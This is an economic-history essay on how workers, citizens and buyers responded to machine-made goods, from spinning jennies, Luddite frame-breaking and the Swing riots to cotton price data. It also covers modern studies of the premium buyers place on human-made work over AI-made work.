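# Public acceptance of machine-made goods, from textile machinery to AI

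## Resisting machines and refusing their products

Some people work in the trade a new machine enters, many more can petition or vote about it, and almost everyone can buy what it makes. What people do in one of these roles often conflicts with what they do in another. In England, where machines took over much of the spinning and weaving of cotton between the 1760s and the 1830s, crowds destroyed spinning machines in districts that lived by weaving machine-spun yarn. Artificial intelligence (AI) now makes pictures, music and software, which again raises the question of whether workers will fight the technology and whether buyers will refuse its products.

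Lancashire weavers joined attacks on the spinning jenny, a hand-powered frame on which one person could spin many threads at once, even though they relied on its yarn. James Ogden (1783) recalled in *A Description of Manchester* that before the jenny, weft, the thread that runs across a cloth, was scarce. Weavers sometimes paid the spinner more for it than they got back from the manufacturer, and dared not complain in case their looms stood idle. Jennies, which children of nine to twelve could work, ended the shortage. Weavers still joined the crowds that smashed them, because they feared that manufacturers would now want finer cloth for the old pay. Ogden mentions nobody who refused the yarn. Later, some owners of large jennies lost business to water-powered machines that spun better warp, the lengthwise thread, and the grievance of one of them led to a drunken resolution to destroy the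 new machines. Ogden promoted the Manchester trade and called the country people who joined in "deluded", so his account of their motives needs some caution.

The steps of textile making were mechanised at very different times. Spinning draws out fibre and twists it into yarn. Edward Baines's *History of the Cotton Manufacture in Great Britain* (1835) concludes that James Hargreaves probably began the jenny in 1764, that Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, which drew out the cotton between rollers, in 1769, and that Samuel Crompton completed the mule, which combined the two, in 1779. By 1795, according to the historian John Styles, manufacturers had applied these methods to wool, flax and silk too. Weaving crosses warp and weft on a loom. John Kay's fly shuttle, which the weaver jerked across with a cord instead of throwing it by hand, dates from 1738 in Baines and from 1733 in Mark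 Cartwright's *The Textile Industry in the British Industrial Revolution* (2023). Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but it came into general use only in the early nineteenth century, as History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites* notes. Knitting loops thread into fabric. Its machine, the hand-worked stocking frame, was already in use when Arkwright took out his 1769 patent; Baines describes Jedediah Strutt, one of the partners who backed Arkwright, as an improver of the frame. Finishing raises the nap of woollen cloth and shears it smooth. Gig mills raised the nap and shearing frames cut it. Both machines were still spreading in 1816, when petitioners quoted in Eric Hobsbawm's *The machine breakers* (1952) complained that their numbers were increasing at Trowbridge in Wiltshire.

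This uneven timing explains part of the puzzle, because mechanizing one step of production created manual work at the next. According to EBSCO's reference article on the Luddites, cheap machine-spun thread opened a huge market for cloth, stockings and lace that people still made on hand-operated equipment in small workshops. A handloom weaver in 1800 used machine-spun thread and would later have to compete with power looms.

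### Workers, citizens and buyers

People whose pay or position is at stake resist machines at work through strikes, petitions and machine-breaking, in which workers destroy machinery in protest or to force employers to bargain. The handloom weavers of east Lancashire struck in 1808 and 1818, petitioned Parliament for a minimum wage, appealed to mill owners and finally broke power looms in 1826, according to the Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'*.

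Even machine-breaking is weak evidence of what people thought about machines. Hobsbawm separated wrecking that expressed hostility to a new device from wrecking used as a bargaining tactic by scattered workers who had no strike funds and few other ways to apply pressure. At Melksham in 1738, weavers cut the warps in the looms of a Mr Coulthurst because he had lowered their rates, not because they objected to looms. The Lancashire rioters of 1778–80 did object to new machines, but they spared jennies of 24 spindles or fewer, which fitted in a cottage, and destroyed the larger ones that only a factory could use. Hobsbawm wrote to defend the early labour movement against the charge of blind fury, and he may credit crowds with more strategy than they had. Still, simple hatred of machinery would not easily explain why the rioters spared the smaller jennies. Carl Griffin draws a similar conclusion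 about the outbreaks of 1811 to 1830 in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, arguing that most of the protesters were challenging what machinery did to labour, not innovation as such.

People can oppose machines as citizens, through opinion and law, even when their own jobs are not at risk. Baines found it strange that the middle and upper classes of the 1770s also dreaded machinery; they expected to pay, through the local poor rates, to support the workers it displaced. Hobsbawm adds that merchants and woollen manufacturers in Rossendale passed resolutions against power looms some years before anyone smashed the looms.

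A law can also restrict the product instead of the machine. The weavers of Spitalfields in London rioted in 1675 against machines that let one man do the work of nearly twenty, and in 1719 against people who wore printed calico, a cotton cloth originally from India. Parliament then banned most printed calico from clothing and furnishings from the end of 1722, and lifted the ban in 1774 for all-cotton cloth spun in Britain. Calico was a rival cloth and not a machine-made one, but the episode is relevant because the weavers would not have needed the riot or the ban if buyers had been willing to give up calico voluntarily.

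A buyer refuses a product by not buying it, or by paying more for a substitute, because of how it was made. This is different from the other two acts and can be absent even when they are fiercest. In *Social Unrest*, the local historian Gerald Schofield (1998) describes a crowd in Blackburn in April 1826 that told frightened shopkeepers their property was safe, then went on to a mill, where it broke 212 power looms and tore up the finished cloth in the yard.

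### Why a purchase is not approval

Economists distinguish stated preference (what people say they want or would buy) from revealed preference (what their choices show they want, especially when they spend their own money). Revealed preference is usually the better guide to what will sell but a poor guide to what people approve of, and eggs are the clearest example.

In 2008, 63% of California's voters backed a ban on small cages for laying hens, although 90 to 95% of the eggs Californians bought came from such cages, according to the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk in *Why don't people vote like they shop*. Voters and egg buyers are not quite the same people, so individuals might not have been voting against their own purchases. Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) tested this with real food and real money in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*. Each participant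 first chose a snack: a cheaper cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a more expensive cage-free one, a snack without animal products, or nothing. They then voted on whether to ban the caged-egg option for their whole group. In the control condition, about 80% of those who had just chosen a caged-egg snack voted to ban it.

Why they did so is less clear. Better information about the eggs narrowed the gap, but even with plain labelling, the vote for a ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the market share of cage-free snacks, as Lusk reports in *Why don't we vote like we shop*. One possible explanation is that a lone shopper pays the whole extra cost and changes almost nothing, while a ban binds everybody. If so, the gap should widen in larger groups, but it was wider in groups of about five than in groups of about fifty. Fifty people are far fewer than an electorate, so this does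 not entirely rule out the explanation. The researchers were left with the possibility that people apply different standards as citizens and as consumers. Depending on the condition, between 22% and 43% of those who had bought a cookie bought nothing once the ban removed the cheap one.

An objection to a machine, like an objection to caging hens, is about how a product is made, not what it is like to use. A person can buy power-loom cloth every year and still sincerely want Parliament to ban power looms.

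### What a buyer needs in order to refuse

A buyer can refuse a machine-made good only if they can tell how it was made, care about that, and can afford an alternative that someone still sells.

Buyers often cannot tell from a product who or what made it, or how, so they depend on a label. The Act of 1774 required British all-cotton cloth to carry three blue threads along each edge and an official stamp, and the penalty for forging the stamp was death. These marks certified where the cotton was spun, but not by what method. In experiments, researchers tell people who or what made a product in a disclosed condition and withhold that information in a blind condition. The difference matters for AI because *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that buyers in a blind condition could not distinguish computer games designed by an AI alone from those that people had designed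 with AI help.

Economists can measure how much people care about human-made goods by their willingness to pay, the highest price they would pay for a thing. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-made work, but they did not have to spend any money. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, use the term hypothetical bias for the difference between what people say they would pay and what they really pay. Conlon and Schwardmann avoided this bias with a standard method. The buyer names a maximum price, a spinner picks a price at random, and the buyer gets the game at the spinner's price if it is below the stated maximum. Buyers gain nothing by lying, because their answer determines only whether they buy, not what they pay. If they overstate their maximum, they may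 pay more than the game is worth to them, and if they understate it, they may miss a price they would have accepted.

The human premium, the extra value a person gives a product because they believe a human made it, is the part of willingness to pay that matters most here. It assumes the product's other qualities are equal. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses the term for higher ratings of a work, but in a market the premium has to be extra money that buyers will pay. It surely varies from person to person. *Do consumers really know what cage-free is and what it entails*, an article in *Choices* magazine, reports that some shoppers will pay large premiums for animal welfare and others none.

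Income limited how far people could refuse machine-made goods. Schofield puts a handloom weaver's earnings at up to 23 shillings a week in 1802–1806 and below 8 shillings by 1826. The people with the most reason to avoid power-loom cloth were probably among those least able to pay extra for an alternative.

### The price gap and the human premium

Suppose a buyer wants one pair of stockings and can choose a handmade or a machine-made pair of equal quality. Let v be what the stockings are worth to the buyer apart from their provenance, and h the buyer's human premium. The handmade pair leaves the buyer better off by v + h minus its price, the machine-made pair by v minus its price. The v is common to both and drops out, which leaves a simple rule: the buyer chooses the handmade pair when

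h > price of handmade − price of machine-made.

In a hypothetical town, human premiums are spread evenly from 0 to 5 shillings. When the handmade pair costs 2 shillings more than the machine-made one, the 60% of residents with a premium above 2 shillings buy it. If better machines widen the gap to 4 shillings, only 20% buy handmade, and at 8 shillings nobody does. No one's taste has changed, but an observer might report that the town had stopped caring about handwork.

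Quality shifts the threshold because buyers add the value of any improvement in the machine-made pair to the price gap and subtract the value of any defect. The figures below show the share of buyers choosing handmade, given the same invented premiums and a quality difference that every buyer values at 1 shilling.

| Price gap | Equal quality | Machine-made better | Machine-made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
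| 2 shillings | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| 4 shillings | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| 8 shillings | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The middle columns are closer to what happened in cotton. Baines insisted that the new machines spun better yarn as well as more of it, and that the water frame's hard thread let English weavers make cloth wholly of cotton for the first time. Buyers of that cloth were responding to both quality and price, and their choice puts only an upper limit on their human premium. Someone who buys machine-made cloth at a gap of 8 shillings may have a premium of 5 shillings or none at all.

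The premium for human work has even less effect when buyers don't know who made a product. If they value human work in proportion to how likely they think it is that a person made the product, the premium favors one product over another only to the extent that those likelihoods differ. Conlon and Schwardmann's blind buyers put the chance of a human designer at 58.2% for the human-designed games and 59.3% for the AI-designed ones, so even a very large premium could hardly have made their offers for the two differ.

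How much people buy in total is a separate question, and it may matter more to workers. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. A price cut raises total spending on the good if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1. Baines thought the alarmed classes of the 1770s had failed to see that cheaper cotton would attract so many more buyers that the trade would employ more workers than the machines displaced. That can happen, but sales must rise a lot. If a machine halves the labour in a yard of cloth, people must buy twice as many yards to keep total hours level, and the new hours may go to different people. New buyers also make market shares harder to interpret. Many of them could afford neither version before, so the handmade share can fall even if no existing customer switches.

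The income elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when income rises by one per cent. A good with an elasticity above 1 takes a growing share of people's budgets as they get richer. Handmade goods may well be of this kind, since a wealthier buyer with the same liking for handwork can pay more for it. Whether that is enough to sustain a hand trade depends on how fast the price gap between handmade and machine-made goods is growing.

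## Machine-breaking in England, 1811–1832

The stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire came closer than most machine-breakers to complaining as a buyer would. They said that some merchants were selling bad stockings, and in 1811 they began to smash the frames that made them. They signed their threats "Ned Ludd", after an apprentice who, according to legend, smashed his stocking frame with a hammer when told to adjust it. Workers in Yorkshire and Lancashire borrowed the name in 1812, and "Luddite" has since come to mean a person blindly hostile to technology. *Engines of Mischief* (Randall, 2006) argues that the Nottinghamshire men fit this meaning least well of all.

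### Cut-ups and the stocking trade

The knitters worked machines for a living, so they could hardly object to machines as such. Most rented their frames by the week and owed the rent even when they had no work. Hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work and sold the stockings, paid by the piece, and by 1811 piece rates were falling. The war with France had closed many Continental ports to British goods, the United States had shut its own ports to British ships in 1809, and fashion was turning from breeches and stockings to trousers, as the University of Nottingham's *Lace is the fabric of romance* notes. Outsiders had also been buying frames to rent out, which brought more knitters into the trade than it could support.

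An ordinary "full-wrought" stocking was shaped on the frame. For cut-ups, workers knitted a flat piece of fabric on a wider frame, cut stockings out of it, and sewed them up with a selvedge, or finished edge, at the back. This was cheaper, partly because a wide frame took much less skill, so hosiers could give the work to women and apprentices with little training. A wide frame could also produce more at a time. The Victoria County History's *The City of Leicester* (1958) describes wide frames of the 1840s that made several stockings at once.

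Knitters objected to the use of wide frames for stockings, though they had long used the same frames to make pantaloons and nobody had minded. In December 1811 the *Nottingham Review* wrote that the crowds were breaking frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because the goods made on them were of little worth, were "deceptive to the eye" and would ruin the trade's name. The stockings made on wide frames, called cut-ups, looked like the superior fully fashioned kind, and according to the University of Nottingham, hosiers were passing them off as such.

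Not everyone in the county accepted the *Review*'s account. The *Nottingham Journal* described the frames as a new construction, and the Duke of Newcastle wrote that a new machine was letting manufacturers employ women in place of men. Randall's history of the wide frame supports the *Review* on the age of the device, but the Duke's remark about women had some basis. By the end of November the crowds were also breaking frames worked at reduced prices and, in some instances, frames worked by women. Bad stockings were a genuine grievance and a respectable one to air in public, but the knitters also wanted to keep up their rates and keep cheaper workers out.

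The frame-breakers chose their targets with some care. Early in 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold removed the jack-wires from frames making cut-ups, which stopped the frames without ruining them. The hosiers involved would not compromise, and on 11 March a crowd at Arnold broke about fifty frames. On 10 November attackers broke into a hosier's house at Bulwell, where they smashed all the wide frames but spared the standard ones. They also wrecked the furniture in revenge for the man the defenders had shot dead. Russell's *The Luddites* quotes a count of 624 frames broken by the end of February 1812.

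### The declaration of 1 January 1812

The knitters believed that the law was on their side. *Andrew Ure on the Early History of the Hosiery Industry* (1836) records that Charles II granted their London society a charter in 1663. The knitters read it as allowing only full-wrought hose and authorising them to destroy frames that made deceitful goods. They cited the charter at the start of their declaration of 1 January 1812, reprinted in the Marxists Internet Archive's *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812*. They then pronounced an Act of 1788 against frame-breaking void because, they said, its promoters had deceived Parliament, and listed the frames they would break.

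In the part of the list that concerned wages, the knitters asked for existing agreements to be kept. They threatened every frame whose owner did not pay the prices that masters and workmen had agreed, and for two kinds of lace they named the years of the agreements, 1809 and 1810. They also insisted that lace frames should work "by the rack", a standard count of meshes used in reckoning pay.

Some employers paid their workers in goods, a practice known as truck. The knitters made their broadest threat over this, promising to destroy frames of any description whose workers did not receive "the current coin of the realm". According to Hansard, the printed record of parliamentary debates, a member of the Commons who had partly blamed truck for the disturbances explained in February that he had been referring only to the lesser employers, not to most of them.

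The "spurious articles" were mostly lace. The knitters named single-press net, warp lace made from single yarn, another warp lace with what they called a two-course hole, and plain silk work that did not match its gauge. They also included any frame "not marking the work according to quality". The printed text, which omits some passages, does not mention cut-ups, but other Luddite letters address the issue. One of the earliest, probably to the Bulwell hosier, demanded work in "full fashion", and a letter of March 1812 to a hosier at Eastwood demanded "full fashion full price and proper size".

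That last phrase combines complaints about quality and pay, as does the declaration, which often condemns a kind of lace and the price paid for it in the same clause. The two were hard to separate in practice. One hosier whose frames the crowds broke in November 1811, at Sutton-in-Ashfield, made mostly cheap grades at reduced prices and paid for much of the labour in goods, so a knitter who worked for him had all three complaints against the same employer.

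The demand for quality marks would have helped buyers most. Like the blue threads required in British cotton cloth after 1774, a mark would have shown customers a difference they might otherwise have missed. But the declaration was addressed to hosiers, lace manufacturers and frame owners, and contained no request to the people who bought stockings. If cut-ups really did deceive the eye, an appeal to customers would have had little effect without such a mark.

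Pressure on the hosiers brought results for a time. After the attacks of March 1811, a meeting of Nottingham hosiers recommended the old prices for all full-fashioned work. Another meeting in November moved prices closer to what the workmen wanted, and some makers of plain silk hose agreed to pay sixpence more a pair. The knitters thanked them in a public address that named the firms, which Randall takes as a promise to leave those firms' frames alone. The agreements failed because nobody could bind the hosiers who had not signed.

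### Byron's claim and the evidence of sales

On 27 February 1812 Lord Byron gave his first speech in the House of Lords, opposing a bill to make frame-breaking punishable by death. According to Hansard, he said that one kind of frame let one man do the work of many, but that its product was "inferior in quality; not marketable at home". He added that masters hurried it out for export and that the trade called it "Spider work".

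Byron's claim implies that British buyers had examined the new goods and rejected them, which is hard to reconcile with the knitters' own case. If nobody at home would buy the goods, they could not have deceived home consumers, and the knitters would not have needed Parliament to ban them. The Earl of Lauderdale also contradicted Byron in the same House that July, when he spoke on the knitters' bill. He said the article it would prohibit was in great demand both within the country and for export, as the Luddite Bicentenary's *24th July 1812* (2012) reports from the parliamentary debates.

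Neither man gave figures, and each was arguing for one side. They may also have meant different goods. "Spider work" sounds more like flimsy lace than stockings, and Lauderdale asked what the people of Nottingham would say if Parliament banned worsted and thread stockings so that everyone had to wear silk. He is unlikely to have used stockings as a comparison if the bill itself had been about stockings. By then a committee had recommended removing certain hosiery clauses from the bill, so he was quite possibly defending single-press lace.

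The hosiers' behaviour is better evidence of demand for cut-ups. They kept making them when knitters disabled their frames, and many continued after a year of attacks, at the risk of losing their property. They are unlikely to have taken that risk for stockings they could not sell. The Luddites themselves provided similar evidence about lace. In one poster, they accused the Nottingham hosier Charles Lacy of making £15,000 from "fraudulent" cotton net while reducing seven hundred workers to poverty. The sum may be exaggerated, but the accusation makes no sense unless the net was selling.

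Byron also spoke of manufactures "rotting in warehouses", but this is weak support for his claim because goods were piling up in other trades as well. In April 1812, merchants and manufacturers in Yorkshire heard that woollen cloth worth over £1,000,000 was lying unsold in their county. Closed foreign markets explain the unsold goods more simply than customers generally refusing to buy, and the change of fashion hurt sales of well-made and badly made stockings alike.

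People seem to have bought cut-ups, but it is less clear whether they knew what they were buying. Lauderdale's comparison does not help settle this, because a shopper can tell worsted from silk without being told. Buying a cheaper cut-up that was sold as one would show that the buyer preferred a lower price to a better stocking, but buying one that was sold as a full-fashioned stocking shows only that the buyer could not tell the difference or did not look.

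In either case, we can learn little about a human premium from the purchase, because people made both kinds of stocking on hand-worked frames. A customer who insisted on full-wrought hose would have been paying for fit or durability, not because a person had made them.

### Two bills in Parliament

In 1812 Parliament considered both the knitters' complaint and their violence, and it dealt with them very differently. Under the Act of 1788, courts could already transport frame-breakers overseas for fourteen years. On 14 February, ministers introduced a bill to raise the penalty to death. Opponents in the Commons objected that nobody had yet been prosecuted under the existing law, and that witnesses unwilling to see a neighbour transported would be even less willing to see him hanged. Sir Samuel Romilly asked for a committee of inquiry, arguing that no member could say whether the riots came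 from ill-treatment by the masters or from a determination to destroy labour-saving machinery (Hansard, *Frame Work Bill*).

The government refused to wait, and the bill became law on 20 March, five weeks after its introduction. *An Act for the more exemplary Punishment of Persons destroying or injuring*, reproduced in full by the Statutes Project, prescribed death for breaking a stocking or lace frame, for cutting the goods in the frame, and for breaking into a building intending to do either. If attackers broke a frame in the house of someone who did not own it, that person had to tell the owner within twenty-four hours and go before a magistrate within forty-eight. Ministers had heard that knitters were conniving at attacks on the frames they rented, and meant this clause to make that harder.

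The Act was due to lapse on 1 March 1814. The Nottinghamshire assizes of March 1812 had to use the old law because the offences predated the new one, and they transported five men. Randall thinks that the Act and the extra troops changed the mood of the region, although the town clerk of Nottingham had warned that informers would stop talking if their evidence could hang a man. In December 1813 the Commons debated a replacement that would make transportation for life the sentence (Hansard, *Frame Breakers' Bill*). Some frame-breaking continued after 1812, including the attack on John Heathcoat's lace factory in 1816.

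The knitters' own bill took much longer. Their leader, Gravenor Henson, and a United Committee of knitters lobbied for more than five months, and in April they collected over 10,000 signatures within days for a petition against frauds in the trade. According to the Luddite Bicentenary (2012), a website that retold the events day by day, their witness Thomas Large told a Commons committee that hosiers' practices had deceived the consumer and wrecked the trade. Large thought the wartime blockades had led hosiers to adopt these practices. He wanted a ban on single-press lace and limits on renting out frames, though he accepted that fewer people would then have work.

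The committee's first report, of 27 May, supported nearly all the knitters' demands. The committee dismissed the charter as a dead letter but agreed that "fraudulent work" was the principal cause of the trade's decline. According to the Luddite Bicentenary's summary, it recommended banning cut-ups, single-press lace, and goods of single cotton and single worsted, and ending truck.

The committee had based its first report almost entirely on the knitters' evidence. The hosiers then petitioned, and the committee heard those from Nottingham at length. The Leicester hosiers said their own testimony would be much the same. The hosiers objected to various clauses in the bill and changed the committee's mind. In its second report, printed in the Luddite Bicentenary's *16th July 1812* (2012), the committee still accepted that workmen suffered various deductions from their pay, but it doubted that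 legislation alone could cure this and said that trade should as far as possible "find its own level". It strongly recommended removing certain hosiery clauses.

The committee kept the regulations for lace, hoping they would calm relations between masters and workmen and bring lace into wider use by ensuring that it was serviceable. The knitters' best argument from the consumer's side was that buyers who could not tell sound lace from flimsy might stop trusting any of it, so a rule on quality could raise sales for everyone. The committee was not certain that the bill would work, so it called it something of an experiment and proposed that it expire early in 1815.

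The Lords rejected the weakened bill in a single afternoon on 24 July. Lauderdale said that demand should regulate supply and called it monstrous to prohibit a cheap article to make room for an expensive one. He also opposed a minimum wage, arguing that masters would dismiss workers in slack times rather than pay it. The Earl of Liverpool, the prime minister, praised *laisser faire* and said that Britain owed its superiority in manufacturing to machinery. Lord Holland, who had spoken in February against hanging frame-breakers, agreed with them that Parliament should not restrict what hosiers could sell.

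### Leicester in the 1840s

Thirty years later the knitters were still complaining about cut-ups. They petitioned Parliament in 1843, and the government appointed a commissioner, R. M. Muggeridge, who spent nearly two years among them and reported in 1845. The Victoria County History draws on his evidence for Leicester, by then the largest centre of the trade, with 18,494 frames against Nottingham's 14,595. Many workmen blamed their poor wages on "spurious" hosiery, a term already in use in 1812, and on cut-ups, both of which hosiers could produce more cheaply than fashioned stockings.

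The earnings do not fit the complaint neatly. By an 1843 estimate, a man could make 11 or 12 shillings a week on a wide frame but only 7 on a narrow one. In the 1820s and 1830s, knitters on frames that made several stockings at once were also somewhat better off than those on frames that made one at a time.

The workmen may still have been partly right. A knitter on a wide frame could earn more by making more stockings, while the low price of those stockings reduced what hosiers would pay for fashioned ones. In that case, the men who stayed on narrow frames lost out, and those who could move to wide frames had good reason to. Not everyone could, because the new wide frames were heavy and needed more strength. This was the main reason children of seven or eight no longer worked at frames. Knitters had complained in 1811 that wide frames let untrained women and apprentices into the trade, but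 a generation later the equipment favoured strong adults.

Low pay had several causes besides cut-ups. Muggeridge thought that the trade had too many workers, and knitters lost much of their earnings to deductions. Frame rent averaged 1 shilling and 10 pence a week among the thirty witnesses who stated it. Separate charges for winding, seaming, standing room in the shop, and taking in and putting out the work averaged 3 shillings and 10 pence a week among forty-five Leicester men who gave figures. Truck, or payment in goods, had survived an Act of 1831 against it, and by one estimate it affected a fifth of the workers in the town and four-fifths of those in the county. Witnesses said that wages had halved since 1815. The Victoria County History rejects that claim but accepts that living standards had become much worse.

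Enough people bought cut-ups to keep hosiers making them for over thirty years, but others evidently still bought fully fashioned hosiery. *The Framework Knitters of Derbyshire* (1951) reports from the commission's evidence that the county had 5,697 narrow frames and only 466 wide ones, so about one frame in thirteen was wide, and that knitters there mostly made fashioned or ribbed hose. Muggeridge expected consumers to insist on better quality, and he recommended better-made and better-designed stockings to revive the trade.

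### The croppers and the power looms

In Yorkshire the dispute was much more directly about a machine. Croppers finished woollen cloth by trimming its raised surface with heavy hand shears, and shearing frames threatened to take over their whole craft. They had already lost the legal battle over the gig mill in 1809, when Parliament repealed the old regulations. As trade declined, small master dressers who finished cloth by hand had much higher costs than mills with frames, and some reluctantly bought frames themselves. Their customers seem to have been unwilling to pay the difference for hand-cropped cloth.

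The attacks began in February 1812, when about a hundred men with blackened faces broke frames near Huddersfield. By early April most of the small dressers had taken down their frames or seen them smashed. The large mills were harder targets. About 300 people did some £700 of damage at Horbury on 9 April, but a few nights later William Cartwright and a handful of soldiers held the fortified mill at Rawfolds against about 150 attackers. Two of the attackers died, according to the Victorian Web. Later that month gunmen murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall. The small dressers did not put their frames back, but the fortified mills kept theirs running. Mass hangings in January 1813 ended the movement.

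Some croppers also attacked the cloth itself. In Leeds they cut eighteen pieces of machine-dressed cloth to shreds. They hated its finish, but they were workers competing with the machine rather than customers for the cloth.

The Lancashire and Cheshire attacks targeted power looms, which had only just become profitable for weaving coarse calico. Handloom weavers had tried and failed to negotiate limits on their use. On 14 April 1812 a crowd of more than 3,000 destroyed the looms in one Stockport mill and cut up the work in progress. At Middleton on 20 April, defenders of Daniel Burton's factory fatally wounded five attackers, and its owners soon announced that they would stop using their looms. Four days later rioters burned down a mill with some 170 steam looms at Westhoughton, causing a loss of more than £6,000. Food riots and political plots ran alongside these attacks, so not everyone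 in the crowds was there because of the looms. The government had perhaps 35,000 troops available across the disturbed regions, and the weavers won no concessions on power looms.

### The Swing riots

These episodes don't show how much of the violence machines caused. The Luddite years also brought bad harvests, expensive bread and lost export markets, any of which might have caused riots on its own. The best statistical evidence comes from farming. Between 1830 and 1832, farm labourers and village craftsmen in England staged more than 3,000 riots, known as the Swing riots after the fictional "Captain Swing". They burned property and attacked officials, and in the second half of 1830 alone they attacked 514 threshing machines.

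Before threshing machines arrived, labourers threshed by hand, using a flail to separate grain from its husks. This work could provide up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold and a water-powered one about tenfold. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) asked whether places with more of these machines had more riots and, if so, whether the machines were the reason.

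Nobody at the time had counted the machines, so the two economists searched 118,758 issues of sixty regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that offered farms with threshing machines or listed a manufacturer's customers. They added machines named in official surveys of agriculture, then matched these records to riots in 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with at least one. After adjusting for population density, the share of farm workers, distance from the first riot and similar factors, they found that each additional recorded machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

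The correlation could understate the machines' effect on unrest, because farmers who feared riots might have avoided buying them. It could also overstate the effect, because some unmeasured feature of a parish might have encouraged both machines and unrest. Newspaper advertisements also missed most of the machines. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshers, only 36 had an advertisement mentioning one.

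Caprettini and Voth therefore used instrumental variables, a method that requires an "instrument", which here means something that affected the number of machines in a parish and could affect riots only through the machines. They chose the share of land with heavy clay soil. Clay in Britain was generally hard to work and less suitable for wheat, the only grain that early machines could thresh at a profit, so parishes with more clay should have had fewer machines regardless of how discontented their labourers were. If those parishes also had fewer riots, the difference in machines is the likely reason.

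They had both. With the same adjustments, a parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a parish with none, and 0.218 fewer riots. Dividing one difference by the other gives the estimated effect of a machine:

0.218 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots per recorded machine.

Allowing for differences between regions raises the estimate from 6.4 to about 6.6. Both figures are surprisingly large next to the simple correlation. Caprettini and Voth attribute the difference to the problems that had lowered the correlation, above all the missing machines. The missing machines also affect how to read the 6.4. If the newspapers and surveys recorded only about one machine in nine everywhere, as the 36 parishes out of 320 might suggest, each recorded machine represents nine real ones, and the effect would be nearer 0.7 riots per machine. This correction is rough, but the result is more believable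 and still large for a single piece of farm equipment.

The method fails if clay affected riots by some route other than machines, for example if wheat parishes had poorer or more crowded labourers. Caprettini and Voth found no link between heavy soil and population density, occupations, spending on poor relief or the share of land under cereals. Clay also did not predict unrest in the decades before 1830, but riots were so rare then that this check has limited power. Wheat parishes may also have offered more winter threshing work to begin with, so that their labourers had more to lose from any shock to farm employment. The checks do not fully rule this out, but they make the machine explanation much more likely.

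The link between threshing machines and riots was stronger in some parishes than in others. Caprettini and Voth divided the parishes by distance from the nearest of fifteen manufacturing centres. In the nearer half, the link was about a third as strong as in the farther half, probably because labourers who lost their threshing work could leave for a job in town. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, where labourers had once kept a cow or a few sheep. The soil method was too weak to use within these smaller groups, so both results rest on simple correlations, and the economists call them suggestive. Still, the results fit the idea that people resisted the machines most where they had no other means of support.

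The claim that machine-breaking held back innovation has much weaker support than the claim that machines provoked the riots. In the abstract of a working paper with the same title as their 2020 article, Caprettini and Voth (2017) wrote that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas affected by the riots. The 2020 article does not include this result and covers only the causes of the riots.

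Unlike a wide stocking frame, a threshing machine turned out the same product as before with less labour. Buyers at market could not tell machine-threshed wheat from wheat threshed with a flail, and the difference was even harder to detect in bread. Townspeople therefore had no practical way to favour hand-threshed grain, however much they sympathised with the labourers, and their bread purchases do not show whether they would have wanted to.

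## Cotton yarn and cloth: what buyers did as machines cut the price

Shoppers could not tell how the yarn in a cotton gown was spun or how the wheat in a loaf was threshed. Cotton is still the better case for studying buyers, because its price fell a long way, its quality changed, and some cotton firms left detailed accounts.

### Prices and quantities

Harley, in *Prices and Profits in Cotton Textiles during the Industrial Revolution*, took prices mainly from the books of three firms, two that spun cotton and one that gave out yarn to hand weavers. Yarn is graded by its count, the number of 840-yard hanks in a pound, so a higher count means a finer thread. Adjusted for the cost of living, the price of coarse 18-count weft fell from 47 pence a pound in the early 1780s to 10 pence in 1825–27, and that of 40-count warp fell from 168 pence to 20. Fine 100-count yarn fell from 761 pence in the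 late 1780s, when its price records begin, to 52 pence in 1825–27.

Cloth prices fell more slowly at first, because weaving methods hardly changed until the 1820s. Harley's most detailed cloth series covers a plain calico that weavers made for printers. A standard piece was 29 yards long (Allen 2016, *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*). The table below divides the price of a piece, in shillings adjusted for the cost of living, into the raw cotton, the spinning margin (the price of the yarn minus that of the cotton in it) and the weaving margin (the price of the cloth minus that of the yarn in it).

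| Years | Cloth | Raw cotton | Spinning margin | Weaving margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1782–85 | 49.0 | 11.4 | 31.5 | 6.1 |
| 1796–1800 | 30.9 | 11.8 | 8.2 | 10.9 |
| 1806–10 | 15.8 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 1811–15 | 19.5 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 10.1 |
| 1826–30 | 9.8 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The price of the cloth fell by 39.2 shillings, or four-fifths, over the whole period. Spinning accounts for 29.0 shillings of the fall, raw cotton for 8.6 and weaving for only 1.6. These are wholesale prices for unfinished cloth. Shoppers also paid for bleaching, printing and the retailer's profit, so shop prices probably fell by a smaller proportion.

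Manufacturers did not keep the savings for long. Arkwright and his partners grew rich under their patents, but rivals challenged the patents and expanded quickly in the 1780s. Harley found no sign of unusually high average profits after that. The sample was only three firms, but all were successful, so their profits were probably higher than the industry average. This makes it more likely that most of the savings went to buyers.

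People bought far more cotton as it got cheaper. Chapman (1904), in *The Lancashire Cotton Industry*, gives average imports of raw cotton as 4.4 million pounds a year in 1771–76, 16.2 million in 1781–87 and 28.8 million in 1788–92. By the early 1830s British manufacturers were using about 280 million pounds a year. Foreign buyers took much of the cloth, and Harley attributes the sharp fall in cloth prices after 1805 partly to the wartime blockades that cut off those buyers.

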